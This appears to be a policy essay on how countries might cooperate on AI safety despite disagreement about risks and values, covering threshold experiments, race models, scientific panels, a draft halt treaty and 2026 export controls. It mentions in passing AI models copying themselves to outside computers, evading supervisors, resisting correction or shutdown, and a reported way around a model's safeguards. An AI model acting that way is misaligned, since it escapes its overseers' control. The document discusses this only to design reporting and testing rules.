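Countries that agree about the odds can still fail to cooperate if none of them knows where the danger begins. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played for real money in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, everyone lost a further sum, usually €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but these were not binding.

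| What the students knew | Average target proposed | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| They needed 150 chips to avoid losing €15 | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| They needed 150 chips, and the loss was between €10 and €20 | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| They needed between 100 and 200 chips to avoid losing €15 | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both the number of chips and the loss were uncertain | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

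Cooperation broke down when the students didn't know the danger point, but uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. Students who didn't know the danger point proposed higher targets than those who did, then bought about half as many chips. When only the danger point was uncertain, 82 per cent bought less than they had pledged.

If everyone knows that the group needs 150 chips and the others have bought 135, the last student can prevent a loss of €15 by buying the last 15 chips for €6. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* says that in such a case "nature herself enforces an agreement". But if the danger point could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by only 1 percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 return, which is less than the €1 the chip costs.

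A narrower range makes each chip more valuable. With a range of 145 to 155, each chip lowers the chance of the loss by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50. With a range of 140 to 160, it lowers the chance by 5 points, worth €0.75, and the students are again better off keeping their money. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) put the dividing line at a range 15/(1 − 0.05) = 15.8 chips wide and tested ranges on both sides of it.

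The 500 students behaved much as the theory predicted. With a range of 145 to 155, four of the ten groups made themselves completely safe, and each of the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. With a range of 140 to 160, every group suffered the loss. The share of students who kept their pledges fell from 98 per cent when they knew the danger point to 80, 55, 46 and then 18 per cent as the range widened. The results for the known danger point and the widest range match the 2012 results, so they probably come from the same groups, and the new evidence is in the three ranges between.

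These students decided once, under one level of uncertainty, whereas governments act repeatedly and learn along the way. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a ten-round game with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Groups of six paid into a common fund, and if the fund fell short of its target, each member lost 90 per cent of what they had left. Some groups knew the target was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240, but halfway through, some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

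Groups warned that the danger point lay between $84 and $156 paid in $109 on average, little more than the $101 paid by groups that received no warning. A narrower warning, of $108 to $132, raised the average to $124. Seven of the ten groups that received it reached $120, compared with three of the ten that received no warning. The increase in payments was statistically significant, but the difference in how many groups reached $120 could be due to chance. Only two of the seven paid the $132 that would have made them completely safe.

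These results suggest that governments may achieve very little by modestly reducing uncertainty, but a great deal by reducing it slightly more. The exact dividing line won't carry over to countries, because it depends on the prices in the game. The players were also equals, with small sums at stake and no voters or companies to answer to. Countries have tools that the students lacked, such as trade sanctions like those in the Montreal Protocol. Barrett and Dannenberg thought such sanctions could work even when the danger point is unknown.

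These games resemble AI less than they resemble climate change. Nobody has shown that AI has a single danger point, and safety effort has no common unit like a chip or a tonne of carbon. In the invented programme, effort lowers the risk gradually. The experiments are more relevant to red lines, such as a limit on computing power beyond which people might lose control of a model. Even an uncertain line may be better than none, since Hurlstone and colleagues cited earlier work in which groups cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

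The students also all knew the same odds, so the experiments measured the effect of shared uncertainty. A dispute about the odds could have a worse effect. The average loss was €15 in every version, so the experiments did not test whether the size of the loss matters, and the students never had to bargain with someone who expected to lose much less.

### What rivals know about each other

Governments in a race are also unsure how capable their rivals are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that more information can either raise or lower the danger.

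In their model, two states race to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a capability *x* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is *x* − *s*. The winner's technology works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Winning safely is worth 1, and a disaster leaves both states with 0. If one state wins safely, the other gets 1 − *η*, where *η* measures the hostility between them.

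The better performer is more likely to win, but luck also plays a part, which shrinks as the race's decisiveness, *m*, rises. A state with a performance lead of *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)). If its lead is 0.1, it wins about 52 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 73 per cent when *m* is 10, and 99 per cent when *m* is 50. A more decisive race is usually more dangerous because giving up a little safety raises a state's chance of winning by more.

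Suppose that both states know each other's capabilities and that the slightest lead decides the race. The leading state then chooses a safety level equal to its lead in capability divided by the level of hostility, *η*, up to a maximum of 1. If hostility is 0.9, a lead of 0.9 lets the state be completely safe, a lead of 0.45 brings a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.09 brings a 90 per cent chance. A state therefore takes more risk if it learns that its rival is close behind than if it learns that it is far ahead. These percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

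On average across all possible gaps in capability, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when the race is highly decisive. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' plotted example, openness becomes more dangerous at *m* = 6. The case in which neither state knows even its own capability is the safest, or at least never more dangerous than secrecy.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated the model with Cold War history. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 publicly showed the United States that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American satellite project. Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles but revealed little. The United States believed it was far behind and built missiles rapidly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme secret and did not set off a race.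 The model fits these cases, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so the cases are weak evidence that it would predict others.

Even a large known gap may not be reassuring. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier model, from Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a larger gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high.

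Leader and Challenger therefore have a reason to be careful about what they exchange. Joint tests that rank their AI systems could reveal that the two countries are nearly level, and each might then test less to get ahead. They could share testing methods and incident reports without sharing performance scores. The model also assumes that each state knows exactly how dangerous its own choice is. A sceptical Challenger would underestimate that danger and might take fewer precautions than the equations suggest. Companies also make many of the AI safety choices that the model assigns to states.

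### Public worry and government belief

Governments seldom publish their estimates of AI risk. Opinion polls cover many countries, but they measure public attitudes. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports surveys from 25 countries in the first half of 2025. Across those countries, a median of 34 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 42 per cent felt both equally. The United States and Italy had the highest share of mainly concerned people, at 50 per cent, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). South Korea had the lowest, at 16 per cent, followed by India at 19 per cent. Pew did not survey China.

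Differences within a country can be larger than this. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that 59 per cent of Greeks aged 50 and over were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 18 per cent of those under 35.

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, found excitement and nervousness almost equally common, often in the same people. In June 2026, GZERO Media (2026) reported a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose immigration or energy security.

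None of these figures can go into the formula for what a country will pay. Pew asked about daily life, so respondents may have been thinking of jobs or fake videos rather than a catastrophe. Their level of worry also doesn't measure how likely a catastrophe is or whether a particular treaty would help. Governments have other sources of information, including intelligence agencies, armed forces and AI developers, and their decisions reflect some interests more than others.

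The American public is among the most worried in Pew's survey, while the US government rejects global regulation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports a poll in which 41 per cent of Americans expected federal regulation not to go far enough and 27 per cent expected it to go too far. The public and the government also disagree about who is ahead in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), three times as many Americans thought China was more advanced as thought the United States was, though many were unsure. The president says the United States is ahead. Public worry can still make it politically damaging for a leader to refuse a safety agreement, whatever that leader believes about the risk.

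### Whether shared science narrows the disagreement

Two international bodies now assess the evidence on AI. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report summarises what advanced AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well safeguards work, but it doesn't recommend policies. The United States took part in the first edition, in 2025, but declined to back the second.

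The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must produce an annual summary for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

The obvious comparison is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. Government delegates approve the summaries of its reports line by line. This is slow, but it informs governments that are sincerely unsure and makes it harder for others to feign doubt later about findings they have approved. In 2021 the delegates accepted that it was "unequivocal" that human influence had warmed the planet. The AI Safety Report's writers control its content, so they can work faster and more frankly, but governments can more easily ignore what they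 write.

Even the IPCC took a long time to narrow some important estimates. In 1979 American scientists estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The IPCC gave the same likely range in 2013 and narrowed it to 2.5 to 4°C only in 2021. Agreement on the science also didn't make governments pledge enough. Barrett and Dannenberg noted in 2012 that countries' pledges after the Copenhagen summit virtually guaranteed that they would miss their own 2°C target.

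An AI panel has a harder task than a climate panel. Climate scientists can use well-established physics and long temperature records, while AI systems may change considerably between yearly reports. The AI Safety Report had two interim updates in late 2025 for this reason. A panel can probably settle many disputes about what current models can do, because other laboratories can repeat the tests. It has much less evidence for estimating the chance that people will lose control of future systems, and the report's own experts disagree about that.

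Narrowing the disagreement could make a deal easier or harder. If a panel persuaded Challenger to accept Leader's estimate, the surplus would rise from 4 to 16. If it instead persuaded all three countries to accept 0.6 points, halfway between Leader's and Challenger's estimates, they would value the programme at 12, 9 and 3. Those values add up to exactly its cost, leaving no surplus. A shared estimate of 0.8 points would produce a surplus of 8. A panel should not favour a number because it produces a deal, since the countries are right to reject the programme if the true risk reduction is below 0.6 points.

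If each government expects a scheduled report to support its position, the report can also cause the delay that Yildiz described. Negotiators could agree beforehand on payments that depend on what the panel finds. Otherwise, they may have to wait until new reports no longer change many minds.

A panel can only persuade governments that are willing to listen. The United States voted against the UN panel's membership and announced in January 2026 that it would also leave the IPCC. The best chance of narrowing its disagreement with China may be for American and Chinese scientists to separately run the same safety tests on their own countries' models and compare the results.

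## Agreeing on safety without agreeing on values

American and Chinese scientists could run the same test on a model, get the same result, and still disagree about whether it is safe. A model that answers questions about a banned political movement may fail a Chinese safety test, but if it refuses, Americans may call it censored. Governments that want to share the cost of testing must either agree on which harms to test for or find a way to cooperate without agreeing.

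### What governments mean by safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for anything from factory accidents to threats to the state. China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. A technical standard from February 2024 requires developers to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and their models must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions they should refuse. But China's concerns go beyond political stability. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, also from 2023, the government called for AI that "always remains under human control" and for all countries to have "equal rights to develop and use AI".

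The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 set a goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan supports testing frontier models for national security risks, such as helping people build weapons or attack computer networks. It also told the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk, and to examine Chinese models for "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship".

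The European Union's AI Act of 2024 promises "a high level of protection of health, safety, fundamental rights", so it treats an unfair hiring system as a safety problem in its own right. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable models focuses on loss of control, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation.

The African Union's 2024 AI strategy commits it to an "Africa-centric, development-focused approach". For a country with few data centres, the greater danger may be having no access to useful AI. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) describes most African Union members as putting development first, but warns against treating developing countries as a bloc. It places India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in a separate group that seeks technological and regulatory autonomy, partly to avoid depending on foreign companies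 and rules.

| Aim | Where it is prominent | What someone would have to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | China's 2023 initiative, the EU code | Tests of whether a model resists correction or shutdown |
| Preventing misuse | The American plan, the EU code | Tests of whether a model helps people make weapons or break into computers |
| Political stability | China's rules for generative AI | Large sets of questions about forbidden content |
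| Individual rights | The EU AI Act | Checks for discrimination and invasion of privacy |
| Protection from foreign dominance | The policies of India and Brazil | Local models, data and expertise |
| Equal access | The African Union strategy | Computing power, training and work in local languages |

A government is unlikely to fund tests for something it does not consider a harm. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A country that wanted to study those issues could no longer expect much help from Britain.

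A country may also object to other countries' tests. Suppose Challenger asks the joint programme to add a test for politically destabilising content, at a cost of 4 a year. The test is worth 6 to Challenger and nothing to Adopter. Leader regards it as censorship and would pay 5 to keep it out. The three countries together value the test at only 1, so adding it would reduce their surplus from 16 to 13. If the programme then also adds a test for Chinese-style propaganda at Leader's demand, with Leader's and Challenger's values swapped, the surplus falls to 10. Better evidence about how likely each harm is would not settle this dispute, because the countries disagree about whether these are harms.

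### Agreeing on what to do

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a way around such disputes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). In an incompletely theorised agreement, the parties agree on what to do but not on why. Sunstein observed that judges often agree on how to decide a case, and on a modest rule that covers it, while disagreeing about the deeper theory behind the decision. Similarly, some people may support protecting an endangered species for its own sake, and others because it might be useful to humans. Agreeing in this way saves time and does not require anyone to give up a deeply held belief.

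Countries could agree that a developer must report any model that copies itself to a computer that the developer doesn't control, even though each country would want the report for a different reason. Leader might fear a catastrophe, Challenger a threat to state authority, and Adopter an attack on its banks.

The philosopher John Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for a more demanding kind of agreement, in which citizens with different religions and philosophies accept the same principles of justice, each for moral reasons of their own. They remain loyal to those principles even if their group becomes powerful enough to impose its views. Rawls contrasted this with a truce that lasts only while it suits both sides, and his example was a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. An agreement on AI between the United States and China would probably be closer to the truce. Each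 side would need a continuing interest in keeping it, but they would not need to share an idea of justice.

An incompletely theorised agreement is also different from a vague one. Sunstein noted that people can accept a general principle, such as freedom of speech, without agreeing on what it covers. One way to tell the difference is to ask each party what the agreement requires in a specific case. If a model copies itself to an outside computer, all three countries should answer that the developer must report it. If the agreement requires only that AI be "responsible", they may give three different answers and all believe that they are complying.

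### The case for cooperation across cultures

ÓhÉigeartaigh and co-authors, a group of researchers in Britain and China, applied this idea to AI in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020). They were writing about Europe and North America on one side and East Asia on the other. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The world needs international cooperation on AI to gain its benefits and manage its risks.
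2. Mistrust is a major obstacle, and misunderstanding contributes more to it, relative to real conflicts of values, than people usually suppose.
3. Researchers can reduce misunderstanding by translating documents, exchanging staff and working on shared questions.
4. Where values really do conflict, countries need common standards only for some uses of AI and can differ on the rest.
5. Even where they need a common standard, they can sometimes agree on a practical rule without agreeing on the principle behind it.

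They concluded that there is more room for cooperation than the differences in values suggest. One of their examples of misunderstanding was China's social credit system, a patchwork of blacklists, financial records and local trials that many Western accounts described as a single AI-generated score for every citizen.

The last two premises are the strongest, since countries with very different political systems already trade, fly aircraft and control diseases together. The claim about misunderstanding is harder to assess, because examples can show that misunderstanding exists but not how much mistrust would remain if everyone were well informed. Some conflicts also have little to do with either values or misunderstanding. Beijing understands why Washington restricts sales of advanced chips and still objects to the restrictions. ÓhÉigeartaigh and co-authors make a good case that countries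 can cooperate without shared ethics, but they cannot assume that countries will want to.

### When values return

Countries that leave values out of an agreement may still have to argue about them when they interpret, fund or enforce it. If they promise to report "serious incidents", one government may report a model that evades its supervisors, while another may consider it more serious that a model helped organise a protest. If the budget covers only half the proposed tests, the countries have to rank the harms to choose which tests to run. A government may also hesitate to punish one of its own companies for something it doesn't consider wrong.

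The UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. Jacques Maritain, a French philosopher who took part in the debates around it, reported that people with opposed ideologies agreed on the rights "on condition that no one asks us why". When governments tried to turn the declaration into binding law, they disagreed again and wrote two treaties instead of one. The United States has ratified only the treaty on civil and political rights, and China only the one on economic, social and cultural rights.

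Sunstein's judges also have the advantage of working within one legal system, where a higher court can settle what a disputed word means. No court can do this for the United States and China unless both accept its authority.

Countries with different values can agree on a rule more easily when it depends on something they can all observe. In 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention requiring countries to notify others of the time, location and nature of any nuclear accident that could spread dangerous radiation across borders. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed despite their many other disagreements, and a radiation reading meant the same thing to both. Some AI events, such as the theft of a model's weights, are similarly clear, but "loss of control" will need a much more exact definition before a rule can depend on it.

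### What three recent texts require

The New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact came out of a summit in India in February 2026. The National reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it. The signatories included the United States, China, Russia, Iran, Britain and the EU, according to MeriTalk. This was a diplomatic achievement, since the United States and Britain had refused to sign the statement from the previous summit, in Paris.

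The New Delhi Declaration's wording helps explain why so many countries could accept it. In the text from India's Ministry of External Affairs, the signatories recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and "appropriate policy frameworks". The United States can read this as support for leaving safety to companies, the EU as support for its AI Act, and China as support for its content rules. The signatories also recognise the importance of making AI resources more affordable and "take note" of a voluntary charter, as quoted in IANS's *88 countries, international organisations endorse New Delhi Declaration on AI*.

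TRT World found no concrete commitments in the declaration, which obliges nobody to pay for a test, report an incident or supply a poorer country with computing power. In New Delhi, American official Michael Kratsios could therefore reject global governance of AI while his government signed the document. It does mention one project that could become useful, the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform for sharing technical tools and benchmarks. Countries could use the same benchmark for different reasons, but somebody would have to pay to maintain it.

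Trump and Xi reached a more specific understanding in Shenzhen, on the military use of AI. It has no joint written text, so its content depends largely on what Bessent told CNBC the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved".

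These are three different rules. If a general launches an operation and an AI system then chooses the targets without asking anyone, that breaks the rule about any military decision, may break the rule about major actions, and complies with the rule about launching an operation. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), gives only Xi's general call to keep AI under human control and does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) observed that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

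The understanding requires no payment. Its main drawback would be slower decisions, because a commander who waits for a person's approval may lose to one who does not. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He argued that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds may not be exercising much control, even though a person is "involved".

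The two countries could still turn this into a real agreement, even if their reasons differ. American officers might want a person to be legally accountable for an attack, while Chinese leaders might want to preserve the Communist Party's command of the army. A clearer precedent came in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts. The statement covers a single decision, so it leaves less to interpret, but it too provided no way to check compliance.

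The third text, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), comes from researchers. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the report. Both had worked on the 2020 paper about cooperation across cultures, so the report is partly an attempt to practise what that paper recommended. Its contributors came from several countries, including Germany, Brazil, Russia and Sri Lanka, but the writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions and the Beijing-based conference organisation.

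The report contains much more practical detail than the New Delhi Declaration. It proposes joint tests of frontier models, shared databases, and emergency procedures for suspending dangerous research. The leading developers would be responsible for assessing the risks of their models. The World Bank and regional development banks would set up special funds for AI in poorer countries, and countries that met agreed targets for building technological capacity could receive debt relief.

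None of this binds a government, and the report does not propose how much each country should pay. The report is also less neutral than its practical proposals suggest. It criticises export controls and "small cliques" of countries, and calls for "a community with a shared future", a phrase common in Chinese diplomacy. An American official might support the joint tests and still refuse to endorse the report. Governments would find the report easier to use if they could adopt its proposals one at a time, without the political argument.

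### A common core and mutual recognition

Countries with different values could agree on a small set of safety tests that they all want and let each country add its own. The shared tests would cover the harms that several governments list, such as help with making biological weapons. Each country would pay for its additions and apply them only at home.

In the invented example, suppose Adopter also wants a test of how well models work in its languages. The test costs 4, is worth 6 to Adopter, and doesn't bother anyone else. The table compares a programme that includes every country's extra test with one that keeps those tests separate.

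| Design | Value to Leader | Value to Challenger | Value to Adopter | Total cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common core only | 20 | 15 | 5 | 24 | 16 |
| All three extra tests in the joint programme | 21 | 16 | 11 | 36 | 12 |
| Common core, with each extra test only at home | 26 | 21 | 11 | 36 | 22 |

The separate additions produce the largest surplus because Leader and Challenger no longer have to accept a test they dislike. This works less well if their companies sell models in each other's markets. Leader's developers would then have to pass Challenger's political test to do business there, and the two countries would again disagree about the test, this time as a trade issue.

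The core may also be smaller than it first appears. Every government wants protection from AI-assisted cyberattacks, but some also want to carry them out. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to stay ahead. Tests for biological weapons may be an easier place to start, because an engineered disease could spread back to the country that released it.

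Under mutual recognition, countries accept one another's test results instead of repeating the tests. The World Internet Conference report recommends that major economies begin with high-risk uses of AI. Suppose three countries each test the same ten models a year at a cost of 1 per test, for a total of 30. If they divide up the models and accept one another's results, they spend 10. If each country also repeats a fifth of the other two countries' tests as a check, the total is 14, less than half the original cost.

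Countries can accept the same safety test results while setting different standards for passing. They might all agree that a model refused 80 per cent of a set of dangerous requests, even if one country requires 75 per cent and another 95. American and European medicines regulators already do something similar. Since 2019 they have been able to rely on each other's inspections of factories making many human medicines, but each still decides which medicines to approve. They first spent about five years assessing each other's inspectors.

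Trust is harder to establish where security is involved. About 30 countries, not including China, recognise one another's certificates for secure computer products under the Common Criteria arrangement. In 2014 they restricted recognition largely to lower levels of testing, except where they had agreed on detailed common requirements. Trust can also disappear quickly. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, China grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and European regulators did their own review before letting it fly again.

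Leader would have a similar worry about Challenger's tests. If Challenger passes its own companies' models too easily, Leader saves money but learns little about the danger. Repeating some of the tests would help, but only if Challenger allowed enough access to its models. Leader and Challenger are therefore likely to start by recognizing tests that outsiders can repeat on publicly available models.

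If Adopter has no laboratory, it can accept other countries' results but has none to offer in return. Cai and Guan recommend that developing regions recognise one another's testing tools and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out products under supervision. Neighbouring countries could then share the cost of specialists that none could afford alone. Cai and Guan argue that real inclusion means being able to evaluate models and regulate their purchase, not just signing an agreement.

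## Whether the strategy itself is fair

A country might still reject the plan even if others paid its whole share of the costs. It may object to the outcome (who must stop and who may continue) or to the procedure (who decides), and changing who pays would not fix either problem. Either can be unfair without the other, since two governments could agree in private on a limit that treats every country alike, while a conference of 190 states could vote for one that stops only the poorest.

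Suppose Leader and Adopter pay the full 24 for the joint programme, which gives Challenger safety worth 15 for free, but they require a limit on training. Winning the AI race is again worth 100 to either frontier state, and Challenger has a 40 per cent chance. If the limit cuts that chance to 20 per cent, Challenger loses 20, more than the 15 it gains, and refuses out of self-interest. If the limit cuts it only to 30 per cent, Challenger loses 10 and still comes out 5 ahead. But Leader gains 20 in safety and another 10 in the race, less whatever it pays. Challenger may call this unfair and refuse, either on principle or in the hope of better terms.

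### The argument that restraint freezes the present order

The case for refusing usually goes like this:

1. A limit on advanced AI binds the countries that are behind more than those that are ahead.
2. The present order of countries reflects unequal starting points.
3. A rule that preserves an unearned advantage is unfair.
4. Latecomers may therefore refuse the limit.

Whether premise 1 is true depends on where the limit is set and what happens to existing models. Suppose Leader's largest training run so far used 100 units of computing, Challenger's 60 and Adopter's 5.

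| Limit on new training | Leader's largest model | Challenger's largest model | Adopter's largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 100 | Can rise to 100 | Can rise to 100 |
| 10 units, old models stay in use | 100 | 60 | Can rise to 10 |
| 10 units, developers withdraw larger models | 10 or less | 10 or less | Can rise to 10 |

A limit set at Leader's own level helps the latecomers, because they can catch up while Leader stays at that level. The current ranking stays fixed only in the middle case.

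Leaders can reply that they give up the most, since a halt cancels their training runs and their companies' future sales. This is probably right in absolute terms, but adopters can still lose a larger share of their income. If Leader forgoes 100 a year from an economy of 30,000 and Adopter forgoes 20 from an economy of 1,000, Leader loses about 0.3 per cent of its income and Adopter loses 2 per cent. Leader also keeps earning money from the large models it already has.

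Premise 2 is largely true. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes a type of machine needed to produce them. A country without access to these suppliers can't reach the frontier through effort alone. But "unearned" goes too far, because American companies took large commercial risks and Chinese developers came close to the frontier despite American restrictions on chips.

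Premise 3 is the weakest, because almost any new safety rule leaves earlier gains in place. When the moratorium on commercial whaling began in the 1980s, countries that had hunted whales for a century kept the proceeds, but that was a poor reason to let other countries do the same. It is easier to defend the narrower premise that a rule preserving an earlier advantage is unfair if another workable rule would protect people equally well without preserving it. Latecomers could also end up further behind Leader without a freeze, because Leader might extend its lead in an unrestricted race.

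Latecomers would also suffer if people lost control of AI, so Adopter has good reason to accept some limit, though it isn't obliged to accept the one Leader prefers. Leader has four times as much to lose, so by the same reasoning it should offer better terms before it risks having no agreement. The argument therefore justifies holding out for better terms, including compensation, but not refusing every limit.

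### A halt governed by two powers

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that believes superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. Their draft treaty would stop progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban new training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

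This resembles the middle row of the table. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the ban's threshold. Their owners could keep running them but could train them only a little further. A latecomer could not build a model as large, but it could still use many of the existing ones because their developers have openly released them.

The frontier states would also give up a great deal under the draft. Scher and colleagues concede that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". China would give up its chance of overtaking the United States, but would get equal authority over the agreement even though it is behind. Countries other than these two have the most reason to complain.

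| Matter | United States and China | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| The coalition's regular budget | Pay all of it | Pay nothing |
| Training runs of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors from either can refuse | Need approval from both |
| Surprise inspections | Both must agree | May request one |
| Amendments | Take effect when both agree | May suggest changes |

As the first members of the Executive Council, the United States and China could each block a surprise inspection of their own data centres, which no other country could do. The coalition's inspectors would also pass everything they learned to the American and Chinese governments. A French or Indian company would have to open its training code and data to a body controlled by its two strongest competitors.

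The council could rewrite the main terms without any other member's consent, so a country that joined would be agreeing in advance to whatever changes the council made. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its larger clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making more.

The agreement would also worsen the position of every country that rejected it. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders. As a last resort, they could sabotage or attack facilities in any country trying to build superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that members would not have to enforce the ban on outsiders, but would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce it.

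Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so no country can safely be exempt. If they are right about the danger, force might be justified in the way a quarantine is. A government that sincerely thinks the danger is much smaller would see the same terms as a threat from two stronger states. Whether the coercion is fair therefore depends partly on the risk estimate that the countries dispute.

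They argued for a small council because it can change the rules quickly. They expected it to grow but left open which countries might join. While the council has two members, the rivalry between them may protect third countries, since either member can veto a decision that hurts its friends. The rivalry offers no protection when both members gain at a third country's expense.

Acting quickly also doesn't require all of these powers. The draft already lets the coalition's director-general immediately tighten some limits for thirty days in an emergency, so the other members could have a vote on permanent amendments without slowing the emergency response.

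### Export controls and access to models

An export control is more openly unequal than a halt, because it restricts other countries while the leading country loses some sales but keeps developing AI. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* pointed out that for years American controls covered the chips and tools behind AI but left foreigners free to use the models themselves.

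That changed on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Fable 5 had been available for three days. Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026) described the order as a reversal of American policy, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called it an escalation that might require developers to check their users' nationality.

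The directive cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it saw exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders could not check either side's account.

The order targeted foreigners, but its immediate effect was nearly equal because Americans lost access too. A company that could verify nationality would have cut off only foreigners. Nationality is also a crude measure of danger, since the order would have blocked a British engineer defending a hospital's network but not an American criminal.

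Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process would protect companies, but it would not necessarily give foreign governments a say, even those that had helped with the safety work. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but British customers lost access along with everyone else. According to AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the episode raised the issue of technological sovereignty and pointed to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips.

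The strongest defence of such controls is that a model able to break into computers is dangerous in the wrong hands, and that no government has to supply its rivals. That is a good reason to withhold the most dangerous abilities from anyone who can't show a safe use for them, but a weaker reason to cut off an ally without notice. A country that fears another cut-off may build its own models, leaving more developers to supervise.

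### Rules that only rich countries can staff

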